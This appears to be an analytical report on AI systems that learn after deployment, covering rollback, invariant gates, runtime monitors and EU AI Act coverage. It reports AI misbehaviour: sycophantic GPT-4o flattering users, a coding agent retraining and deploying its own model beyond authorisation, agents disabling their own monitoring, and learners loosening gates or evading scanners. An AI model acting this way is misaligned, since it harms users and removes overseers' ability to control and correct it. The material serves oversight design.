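Tests before release had looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had objected that the new version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Public complaints began as soon as everyone had the update.

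By then ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. Gerken reports in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that one person said on Reddit that the chatbot had praised their decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI declined to comment on that case. Restoring the old model could not help anyone who had already acted on such advice. OpenAI observed that users' saved memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it did not mention reviewing the memories ChatGPT saved while the update was live.

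Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. They do not attribute these cases to the April update, and the trouble continued through the summer, so the figures do not measure the effect of the few days the update was live. The cases are a reason to test a checkpoint for the fault before restoring it, even if it was acceptable when first released.

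Rolling back a learning system often removes good changes along with bad ones. If the payments company reloads Monday's adapter, it loses Tuesday's 1,840 sound edits as well as the 60 bad ones, plus everything from Wednesday. Engineers could then retrain the adapter on the saved sound edits. Recovering only the good changes would have been much harder for OpenAI, because its update combined several changes to the model's training.

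### Reversing effects in the world

When people can't reverse an effect, they can sometimes offset it with a compensating action. A bank that has paid the wrong person can ask for the money back, and a company that has sent customers bad advice can send a correction. OpenAI's change to the system prompt offset the model's behaviour while engineers prepared the rollback, but it did not offset the effects of what the model had already told people.

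The payments company would need several such actions. Programmers would have to search all code merged since Monday for connections that skip certificate checks, and fix them. If any of these connections had gone into use, an impostor could have posed as the bank, so the company would also need to replace its passwords and keys and check its recent payments. These actions would not undo every effect of the fault. New keys would prevent further misuse of the old ones, but the company could not take back any customer account details that had already leaked.

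Compensation is easier if the company plans for it. The assistant's log could record how to offset each outside action, alongside the hash of the current state. Engineers could then list everything the assistant did between Monday's note and the rollback, instead of searching by hand. For actions with no adequate remedy, such as sending private data to an outsider, the company can require a delay or a person's approval, so that it has some chance to notice a fault before the action happens.

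Copies of the bad state can also survive a rollback. A programmer may have saved the assistant's notes on a laptop, another office may have loaded Tuesday's adapter, and the nightly backup contains both. Abdullah X makes a similar point about deleted data, which can be gone from the store used for replay but remain in caches, old checkpoints and other copies. An engineer who later restores the wrong backup could bring the fault back.

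A bad state may also affect other models trained on its output. If the company had used the assistant's code to train a smaller model for another team, that model could have learned to skip certificate checks without containing Tuesday's adapter. Rolling back the assistant would not change the smaller model. To find such models, the company needs to record which state produced each piece of training data. It then needs to roll back or retrain each model it finds and search for the effects that model has had.

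### How detection delay limits recovery

Suppose a harmful change takes effect, the company notices it after d days, and restoring a clean state takes another ρ days. While the bad state is in use, it does h units of harm a day. The rollback also discards the useful learning from before the discovery, worth b units a day. If learning stops when the company notices the fault, the total loss is

L = h(d + ρ) + bd

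Restoring the system one day sooner saves h. Noticing the fault one day sooner saves h + b, which is at least as much. Even if restoration were perfect and instant, the company would still lose (h + b)d.

OpenAI decided to withdraw the release roughly three days after starting it, and completed the rollback about two days later. An instant rollback would have shortened the episode by about two-fifths, and a test that caught the fault before release would have prevented it.

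The formula treats each day's harm as separate, but effects can multiply. Suppose the assistant writes ten unsafe bank connections a day, and people and programs copy existing ones at a rate of 20% a day. After t days the number is

N(t) = (10 / 0.2)(e^(0.2t) − 1)

This gives about 25 after two days and 772 after two weeks, compared with 20 and 140 if nobody copied them. The copies also stay in the product after the rollback, and programmers may keep copying them until someone removes them.

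Delay can even make restoration impossible. If a company keeps checkpoints for K days and notices a fault more than K days after it appeared, every remaining checkpoint contains the fault. If the time to detection follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m days, the chance that no clean checkpoint remains is e^(−K/m). With checkpoints kept for 30 days, that chance is about 5% if detection takes ten days on average and 37% if it takes 30. The company can avoid this by keeping one old checkpoint permanently, but going back to it may mean losing a year of learning.

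Tallam argues from the same concern that reviews should keep pace with the deepest layer that is changing. If an adapter changes every night and reviewers test it once a week, a harmful update will be in use for three or four days on average before the next test, and longer if that test misses it.

Companies that wait for complaints may wait much longer. If users report one harmful reply in 50, a company should expect about 50 such replies by the time it receives the first report. The reporting rate is probably lowest for faults that people like. For example, users in OpenAI's trial preferred the flattering model, and the payments company's programmers accepted the unsafe code because it ran.

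## Whether limits can be placed beyond the learning mechanism's reach

Rollback cannot recall a leaked customer record or a payment to an impostor, so the payments company has good reason to want a few limits that hold whatever its assistant learns. It could train the assistant to respect them, which stores them in the weights. It could build them into the update mechanism, so that a new state takes effect only if it passes a check. Or it could let the assistant learn freely and enforce the limits from outside, by controlling which actions go through and which files and accounts the assistant can use.

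Let I(z) mean that the invariant holds in state z. Suppose it holds at release, and every update preserves it:

I(z) ⇒ I(U(z, e)) for every experience e

If a limit holds at deployment and every update preserves it, it holds after any number of updates. Showing that every update preserves it is hard, because the proof must cover everything users might do. A company that enforces limits from outside the learning system doesn't need this proof, since it only has to control which of the system's actions take effect.

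### Limits stored in the weights

Training stores a limit in the same numbers that later learning changes, and fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it. A developer can make this less likely by adding a penalty to the training objective:

L = L_task + λV

where V measures violations and λ sets how much they count. Suppose that skipping certificate checks lowers the assistant's task error by 0.3, because more of its code runs first time, and raises V by 0.1. With λ = 2, L falls by 0.1, so training favours skipping the checks. With λ = 5, L rises by 0.2, so training favours keeping them. The developer has to choose λ without knowing how much the task will reward violations. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, object to such penalties because balancing them against the main objective takes extensive domain knowledge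 or additional data analysis.

A developer could also freeze the weights that produce refusals and train only the rest. But the frozen weights get their input from earlier layers, and later layers act on their output, so an adapter attached to any of those layers could stop the refusals without changing the frozen weights.

### Changing only on proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

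The program begins with a problem solver, which acts in the world, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u, which scores how well the future goes. It systematically generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs, until it proves a statement of the form

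u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the current program and go on searching)

The machine then runs the rewrite. The right-hand side includes everything the current program might find later, so the proof also shows that making this change is better than waiting for another. In a relaxed version, Schmidhuber replaces > with ≥, which lets the machine rewrite itself once it has proved that doing so will not make things worse.

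A rewrite may replace the proof searcher itself. The safeguard still applies to such a rewrite, because the proof has to cover every later change it would lead to. If the new program would stop checking its changes and then make harmful ones, its utility would be lower and no valid proof for the rewrite would exist, provided that the axioms are true and consistent and that the utility function u captures the harm.

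Those conditions are very hard to meet for a coding assistant. Somebody would have to write axioms describing how forty programmers react to its suggestions and how a bank's server behaves. A single false axiom could support a valid proof that a harmful change is useful. The machine also has to pass up every improvement it can't prove is useful. Schmidhuber traces this limit to Gödel's result that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs take too long to find.

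Recent self-modifying systems mostly replace the proof with tests. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, the model keeps edits that pass its own practice tests. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that can edit all of its own Python code, with no separation between the agent doing the editing and the agent it edits.

*Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (doubleAI, 2026) describes an agent that works inside another network's training run and can alter that network's data, objective, architecture or even its update rule. The agent operates during training, not in a deployed product, but a deployed agent with the same powers could remove any limit its developers had written into the update rule. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) reviews work on systems that improve their own ability to improve, and identifies independent validation as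 one of the field's central constraints.

### Changing only on statistical evidence

Thomas and colleagues set a more modest standard than proof. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, and design each one to satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the solution it returns. The user chooses g so that a positive value means unacceptable behaviour, and chooses δ, the largest acceptable chance that the algorithm returns a solution that behaves unacceptably. When the evidence is too weak, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and whatever was already in use stays in place.

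In one experiment, the researchers predicted university grades for 43,303 students from nine entrance exams. Standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

Their diabetes experiment is closer to the case of a system that changes after deployment. In a detailed simulation, an algorithm learned from a patient's daily records and proposed new rules for how much insulin to inject before meals. The Seldonian algorithm could return a new rule only if it had enough evidence that dangerously low blood sugar would not become more common. Across 200 trials, it never returned a rule that made low blood sugar more common, and it could improve on the original treatment with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm often returned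 harmful rules, even though its objective included a penalty for low blood sugar.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the statistical method used, and Thomas and colleagues mention two. Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid bound for any independent measurements that stay within a known range. Student's t-test needs less data but assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, so with a small or skewed sample the real chance of error may exceed δ.

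The guarantee also covers only one use of the algorithm. If a patient's treatment changed every month with δ = 0.05, and each change independently had the full 5% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful change in a year would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solutions it returns but can't regulate a model that another algorithm has already trained. A company that buys its base model would need to run a separate statistical test on each new version.

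### How many trials a certificate needs

*SMC-ES* (2026), which presents a method for training controllers, uses a form of guarantee that would suit such a test. The guarantee is that, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, the controller breaks its safety constraints or earns less than a stated minimum reward in at most a fraction ε of scenarios. The chance that this guarantee is wrong is therefore at most δ.

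Suppose a company runs an update on n independent tasks and sees no violations. If the true violation rate were ε, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. The company needs that chance to be no more than δ, so

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials, or about 3,000, without a violation. An update with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 still has a 5% chance of passing that test. If a system were updated every night for a year and every update had that rate, about 18 of the 365 would pass by luck.

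To keep 95% confidence across the whole year, the company can divide the 5% among the updates, giving each δ = 0.05/365, or about 0.00014. Each update then needs about 8,900 trials, and the year needs about 3.2 million. More frequent updates raise the number of trials per update only slowly, because n depends on the logarithm of δ. Lowering the permitted violation rate raises it far more, and a limit of 1 in a million would take about 8.9 million trials per nightly update.

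The test also rejects many good updates. An update with a violation rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, has only a 41% chance of completing 8,900 trials without a violation. If the company instead runs about 11,400 trials and allows one violation, the update's chance of passing rises to 68%, with the same protection against bad updates.

If an assistant handles 2,000 requests a day, 8,900 trials amount to more than four days of use, so the payments company would have to simulate most of them. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would still allow two violations a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real requests, which they don't under deliberate attack.

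### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, limits what any such check can do. It applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No single method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has such a property. So nobody can build a gate that accepts all safe programs and rejects all unsafe ones.

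People can still prove that a particular program is safe, and engineers can design programs to make such proofs easier. They can also build a gate that rejects any program it can't prove safe. Such a gate never accepts an unsafe program, though it rejects some safe ones. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns functions over infinite domains, which are irrelevant to a machine that encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

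A language model with fixed weights and a limited context window has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could check them all. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to check in practice. Verification is also difficult because it is hard to define mathematically what counts as harmful.

The theorem also doesn't prevent a computer from restricting what a program can do. An operating system can refuse every attempt to write to a file without predicting whether a program will try.

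### Enforcing limits on actions

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a classic way to use a component that nobody can verify. It pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified. A monitor lets the high-performance controller run, but switches to the verified one before the system reaches a state from which the verified one could not bring it back to safety.

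Consider a warehouse cart moving at 2 metres a second towards a person. The verified controller only brakes, slowing the cart by 2 metres per second every second, and takes 0.1 seconds to start. The cart needs

vτ + v²/2a = 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 metres

to stop, where v is its speed, τ the delay and a the braking rate. If the monitor always switches at 1.2 metres or more, the cart stops in time whatever the learned controller wanted to do. If it waits until the cart is one metre away, even perfect braking is too late. The guarantee also depends on the brakes and sensors working as the engineers assumed, and on the person standing still.

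A coding assistant can easily fall back on leaving its code unmerged. Other systems may have no safe way to stop. An intensive care monitor that shuts down puts its patient at risk. A company can't use an older language model as a verified controller to fall back on, because nobody has verified the older model either.

Qin and colleagues give a strong reason to put limits outside the learner. If engineers train a guarantee into one policy, they lose it when they replace that policy, but an external shield can screen the actions of whichever version is running. This matters a great deal for a system that gets a new adapter every night.

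In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that an external monitor that only watches a program run, and halts it when necessary, can enforce only safety properties. A run violates a safety property at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. "No code that skips certificate checks enters the product" is a safety property, so a monitor that recognises such code can stop the merge.

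"Every programmer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because an answer could always come later. Adding a deadline makes a violation visible, but halting the assistant still doesn't produce the answer. Such a monitor also can't enforce a rule that one client's data must never influence replies to another, because checking that rule requires comparing a run with what would have happened if the data had been different. The company would have to enforce a stricter rule, such as never loading two clients' data in the same session, and would lose some useful functions. A minimum refusal rate applies to many conversations together, so no single run can violate it.

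Monitors that can change or delay an action can enforce more limits than those that can only halt it, but they still have to recognise a bad action. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) placed a separate enforcement layer between simulated robots and their movements, and they report a proof that every action has to pass through it. Across 1,000 trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed partway through a task, robots without the layer always carried on unsafely, while robots with it did so 22.2% of the time.

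The proof covers the route that actions take, while the 96.2% measures how well the rules recognised unauthorised actions. Simpler filters that checked each action beforehand blocked these equally well, but they detected none of the violations that arose during an action, whereas the full layer detected 61.3%. A company that checks only requests for permission could miss many violations that occur after it grants them.

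### A coding agent that replaced its own model

In September 2026 the AI security company Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which describes what a coding agent did when it had access to its own model. One copy of an openly available model powered the agent, and another powered an application that the agent maintained. Both copies loaded from the same checkpoint.

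The application translated plain requests into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented. At first it got every held-out test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, testing tools, training software, the model's weights and the means to deploy a new model.

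The agent traced the problem to the shared model, fine-tuned it and replaced it with the new version. The new model then powered the application and all future instances of the agent, so a request to repair one application also changed the agent that would make later repairs.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix. More capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Irregular deliberately gave the agent access to everything it needed, so the experiments show that ordinary instructions can lead to self-modification, but not how often this happens in real companies.

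The researchers also demonstrated two lasting side effects of retraining. A retrained model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. An agent's retraining removed a refusal the model had learned earlier. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model. If a company later deleted the sensitive document, a copy could remain in the weights, where the filters on the company's document store would not find it.

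Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent's task includes changing the model at all, and how people evaluate and approve the resulting model. Training and deployment can each be legitimate engineering steps, but an agent with permission for both can combine them into a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. A company could let its agent train a candidate model in a sandbox but give someone else the power to deploy it. It could also run the agent and the application from separate copies of the weights, so a bad repair to the application wouldn't change the agent.

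A company that wants to prevent a model from modifying itself has to control write access to the weight files. Removing the training software would not be enough, because the model in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* edited its weights without a training run.

### What the learner must not be able to change

A gate G protects an invariant only if passing it is good evidence that the invariant holds. To rely on that evidence after every update, a company needs the gate to stay at least as strict as it was at the start. If the learner can write to the gate, then G is part of the state z, and one accepted update can replace it with a gate that accepts everything. That update need not break the invariant. The assistant could still check every certificate on the night it loosened the gate, so the old gate might well let the update through. Passing the new gate would then be no evidence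 that the invariant holds.

The same thing happens if the learner can edit the gate's tests. If it can edit the log, people may be unable to find a harmful update or choose a clean checkpoint. If it can change its own permissions, it can give itself access to the gate, the tests and the log. So the learner must not be able to write to its gate, tests, log or permissions. Saved checkpoints need the same protection, because overwriting them could make rollback impossible.

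Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is an exception in theory, because a proof about a rewrite covers all the changes that follow from it. Tests give no such assurance about later updates, so a system that changes itself based on tests needs a gate it can't rewrite. Even the Gödel machine has a few variables, including the clock, that only the hardware can change.

An agent can interfere with its own oversight without having a hostile aim. OpenAI found that agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out their tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

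Indirect routes to a protected limit are easy to overlook. Suppose the payments company's assistant can't edit the scanner that looks for missing certificate checks, but the scanner reads its settings from a file in the same repository as the product. The assistant could change that file in an ordinary merge. To find such routes, the company can list every component and account, then draw an arrow from X to Y wherever X can change Y. No chain of arrows should lead from the learner to its gate, log, tests or permissions. An auditor can check this far more easily than they can check how the assistant would respond to every possible input, but they may miss a route if the list is incomplete.

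The learner can also change its own tests through the data its users produce, without write access to any test file. If the company refreshes its tests each week from code that programmers recently accepted, Tuesday's 60 unsafe edits could enter the tests as correct answers. The company needs at least a core set of tests whose answers come from a different source.

This separation slows improvement, because an agent is often best placed to identify outdated tests but can only propose changes for someone else to accept. The rule also restricts only changes to the tests and doesn't stop the agent from reading them, so companies still need to keep some tests secret.

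### Harms that no action rule describes

Most action monitors would not have caught the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, because it did harm through conversation and each reply might have looked merely friendly. A company could guarantee that another model judged every reply before it reached a user, but each judgement would still have some chance of being wrong. Thomas and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour the user never considered.

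Limits on quantity are useful because they don't require anyone to describe the harm. If the payments company's assistant can move at most £500 a day, and the company takes three days to notice a fault, the direct loss can't exceed £1,500, whatever the assistant has learned. Limits on how many people receive an update, or how many messages an agent can send, work the same way. They help less when a single case can cause severe harm, such as dangerous medical advice to one person.

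Even when a rule describes the right harm, it may be too broad. For example, one rule in Qin and colleagues' robot shield discarded the entire movement on 75–100% of steps.

A rule can also be too narrow, and learning may make the gap matter more. Suppose the scanner recognises the standard command for switching off certificate checks, but not a helper function that accepts every certificate. At first, 3% of the assistant's bank connections use the command and 0.1% use the helper. The scanner always blocks the command, but programmers accept code with the helper because it runs, so each night's training makes the helper more common. The assistant learns to skip checks in the way the scanner misses, even though it can't alter the scanner and the scanner has always enforced its rule. To reduce this risk, the company could treat every blocked merge as a sign of a fault in the assistant, look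 for variants that the scanner misses, and stop training until it has fixed the cause.

### People who hold the keys

Somebody has to be able to correct a bad rule, and anyone who can change the rules can also weaken them. If the company removes everyone's access to the scanner, nobody can fix a rule that misses the helper function. If it gives all forty programmers access, one of them may switch the scanner off to meet a deadline.

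Requiring two approvals helps if both people check the change themselves. If each would wrongly approve a dangerous change 10% of the time, and they judge it independently, both will approve it 1% of the time. If the second person just trusts the first, the chance stays near 10%. The company can also make limits harder to loosen than to tighten. For example, any programmer might be allowed to stop the assistant at once, while a change that gives it more freedom would need two approvals and a day's delay.

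An agent that the software blocks from deploying a model can still ask an engineer to deploy it. In a case like Irregular's, the engineer would see that a broken application now worked, which is a persuasive reason to approve the new model. An approval form should therefore include results on refusals and leaked data as well as on the bug, all from tests that the agent did not run.

The software that enforces permissions may have flaws too. ABC News reports that OpenAI's models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, earlier in 2026. A rule about write access holds only while the access controls work. A company with a very capable agent may therefore want to keep its log and permissions on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach over the network.

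A separate machine doesn't help if the company's own managers decide to remove a limit because it costs too much. The company could require one of the two approvals to come from an outsider, such as the bank whose connections the scanner protects. The bank would then need someone available at night to approve urgent repairs who understands the scanner well enough to know when to refuse.

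## Which runtime changes current law and company policy cover

A bank can veto changes to the payments company's scanner only if the company agrees to give it that power. Laws can impose outside checks without the company's agreement, but lawmakers wrote most of today's AI rules for products that change when somebody releases a new version. A rule may therefore not cover a runtime change at all. If it does, somebody still has to be responsible for the change, and the rule might not require a record of it or a way to undo it.

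Most of these rules don't apply to the payments company's coding assistant, so it is a poor test of them. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are safety components in regulated products and systems for listed purposes, which include recruitment, education and law enforcement but not writing code for a payments company.

In another example, a retailer buys a tool for ranking job applicants from a vendor that built it on another developer's general-purpose model. On Monday, the tool saves a note that managers at one branch prefer applicants who live nearby. On Tuesday night, the vendor's training job updates the retailer's adapter using the recruiters' latest shortlists. On Wednesday, the model's developer updates the weights that all its customers share, after training on a week of conversations.

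### When a change counts as a substantial modification

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, its provider (here, the vendor) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a later change is a substantial modification if it is

unplanned AND (it affects compliance OR it changes the intended purpose)

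where "unplanned" means that the first assessment did not foresee it. The provider must then have the system assessed again. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, examines how this test applies to systems that keep changing.

The European Commission's *Article 43* text makes an exception for learning systems. Changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* text describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

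Lawmakers probably had changes like Tuesday's adapter update in mind. If the vendor's documents explain that the adapter retrains every night, and limit how far accuracy and selection rates for different groups may change, an update within those limits needs no new assessment.

Monday's note is harder to classify. It changes how the tool ranks people, so it seems to fit the recital's description of learning. But CERRE's list of changes that might matter includes retraining, new data sources, revised system prompts and altered filters, not memory. A vendor might not consider a saved sentence a change to its product. Yet if living near the branch correlates with ethnicity in that town, the note could make the tool discriminate, just as a night of bad training could.

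Wednesday's update comes from outside the vendor. CERRE considers a similar case, in which a vendor replaces the underlying model and accuracy changes significantly. It concludes that the answer depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated the replacement. The vendor also has to know that the weights have changed. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and the model's developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. Notice of weight updates would be a sensible term to include, though the article doesn't mention it.

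This exception resembles the FDA's change plans, but the plan itself gets a weaker check. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. According to its recitals, biometric systems are the only ones among the listed purposes that currently involve outside assessors. The recruitment vendor assesses its own tool, so it also decides which later changes count as planned.

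That gives the vendor a reason to describe planned changes broadly. A sentence such as "the tool may adapt to each customer's preferences" would cover almost anything. A regulator would probably reject it because changes must stay within limits that the provider assessed for risk, but how tight those limits must be is unsettled. *Article 96* requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which CERRE described in June as still to come.

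The EU's general guide to product rules lets a provider skip tests of anything a substantial change didn't affect. That works for a lift with a new motor, but with a neural network the provider usually has to run the tests to find out what an update affected.

CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, which would benefit companies that support its work. Its position is still reasonable, because a provider that faced a new assessment after every update might stop fixing faults. CERRE suggests that regulators could catch slow drift by periodically checking whether small updates add up to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would add costs. The provider could keep those costs down by saving the version it first assessed and running the same tests on that version and the current one.

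CERRE lists unlearning among the changes that might affect compliance, so a vendor that trains a system to forget something it learned after deployment may have to ask whether that repair is itself a substantial modification. Reloading an earlier state that has already passed assessment should not raise this question, which gives vendors a legal reason to keep checkpoints.

A planned change to one system can also make another work less well. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to warn staff if they deteriorate on the ward. The second system adjusts its alarm threshold according to the first one's scores. The first system's maker retrains it on data from more recent patients, as its approved plan allows, and its accuracy improves. But a given score now means something slightly different, so the ward alarm may become less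 accurate even though nobody has changed it. Each maker can truthfully report that it made no substantial modification.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

None of these high-risk duties applies to the recruitment vendor yet. The Digital Omnibus moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed purposes such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law, because technical standards were late and many countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Lawmakers did not postpone the articles on reassessment and monitoring, but those articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until the new dates.

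A system already on sale by then comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Suppose the vendor starts selling its tool in autumn 2027 and the tool retrains every night. By 2032 it may rank applicants very differently, but the vendor can argue that its design, including the training procedure, hasn't changed. A regulator could reply that a design includes the weights. The amended article does not settle whether it does. If the vendor's reading prevailed, companies would have an incentive to start selling learning systems before the deadline and then improve them through training, since redesigning them might bring them under the rules.

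### Logs, feedback loops and reversal

Once the duties begin, Articles 12 and 19 will require high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lives, and providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help to identify situations that could lead to a risk or a substantial modification, so they should include some record of Tuesday's training. But the articles don't require the vendor to save the weights or record enough detail for an auditor to repeat the update. An entry stating that the adapter retrained at 11 p.m. and passed its checks might be enough. Six months is also short for a fault that grows slowly. An applicant rejected in January who complains in September may find that the vendor has deleted the logs.

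Article 72 may do more to detect drift. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and to check that the system still complies, whether or not a change is considered substantial. How much drift providers detect will depend on what they measure. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties start.

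Article 15(4) deals specifically with systems that keep learning. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, their developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose two equally qualified groups apply to the retailer in equal numbers, and the tool gives one of them 55% of the top places. Recruiters choose mostly from the top, and the adapter trains on their choices. If each night's training widens the gap from an even split by a tenth, the favoured group's share after n nights is

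0.5 + 0.05 × 1.1ⁿ

which is about 84% after 20 nights. The vendor could weaken the loop by sometimes showing recruiters applicants in random order and training only on those choices, although any bias of the recruiters' own would remain.

The Act does not expressly require providers to be able to restore an earlier state. A provider that finds its system no longer complies must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and rollback is one way of correcting it. The people supervising a high-risk system must be able to override or reverse its outputs, so a recruiter can put a rejected applicant back on the list, but doing so doesn't remove whatever the adapter learned from the rejection.

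### Updates to general-purpose models

The developer behind Wednesday's update already has duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Those rules took effect in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat anything the original developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Wednesday's update therefore doesn't create a new model, but the developer must keep the existing model's technical documentation up to date.

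Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of whole societies. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories commit to updating their safety reports when further training materially changes what a model can do or tends to do. This commitment could cover changes from learning during use, if the developer notices them.

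A company that modifies somebody else's model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold, which is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. To see how far a nightly adapter is from this, take a base model with 30 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, so

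C = 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴

and a third of that is 9 × 10²³. If a night's data comes to 1.9 million tokens, one update takes at most about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations on the same estimate. The company would have to retrain the adapter every night for about 7,200 years to reach the threshold.

A high computing-power threshold makes sense for deciding who should document a model, since few companies that fine-tune a model could describe how its developer built it. But it is a poor guide to whether the model is still safe. Training on just ten examples undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a negligible amount of computing power. Wilf-Townsend makes a related point about laws that use computing power to decide which models to regulate. If models can gain abilities from the people who use them, the amount of training before release becomes a less reliable sign of what they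 can do.

### Telling users that a system has changed

People who work with a system for months learn when to trust it, and even a lawful update can make that knowledge wrong. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that telling users about every update would overwhelm them, while telling them nothing would leave them relying on what they knew about the old version. They propose telling users when a change is large enough to matter, even if it doesn't require a new assessment.

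Their rule works like a drift bound, except that crossing it triggers a notice to users instead of a re-evaluation. The provider chooses what to measure, such as accuracy, robustness and results for particular groups of people, and compares the values after each update with those at deployment. One simple way to measure the change is to add up the absolute differences.

The main example is a system that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer them to a specialist centre or keep them under observation. After new scanner software changes the images, the provider retrains the system, and its overall performance improves slightly. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, which the doctors don't expect. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.91 to 0.92, false alarms fall from 0.08 to 0.07, and the transfer rate for patients over 75 rises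 from 0.30 to 0.42. The distance between the two versions is the sum of these changes, 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.12 = 0.14. If the threshold is 0.10, the doctors get a notice. If the provider had measured only overall accuracy and false alarms, the distance would be 0.02 and the doctors would get no notice.

Ferrario and Hatherley would give each audience a different amount of detail about a change. A doctor would see a short banner naming the affected patients, and an auditor would get the full record. The hospital would also acknowledge the notice, so that investigators could establish who had known about the change if a patient later came to harm. Nobody seems to have tested whether such notices help doctors use a changing system better.

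The rule is also flawed because it always compares the system with the version first deployed. Once an update crosses the threshold, every later update triggers a notice unless it brings the system back towards the original. A rollback to the original triggers no notice because the distance is zero, even though doctors who had adapted to the newer version would see the system's behaviour change abruptly. Comparing each version with the one users last heard about would fix both problems and still catch gradual drift.

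The same approach might work for adapters and shared weights, but running a full set of measurements after every memory entry would be impractical. For memory, showing users the new entry would be simpler. At the retailer, that would mean telling recruiters about Monday's note, but probably not about every note the tool saves.

### Who is liable for what a system learns

Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. The retailer could conceivably become the provider if the recruiters' choices push the adapter beyond what the vendor planned. But the retailer only used the tool as intended, and the vendor's training job made the change. CERRE sees a similar difficulty with agents that drift into high-risk tasks by themselves and considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to purposes that nobody chose.

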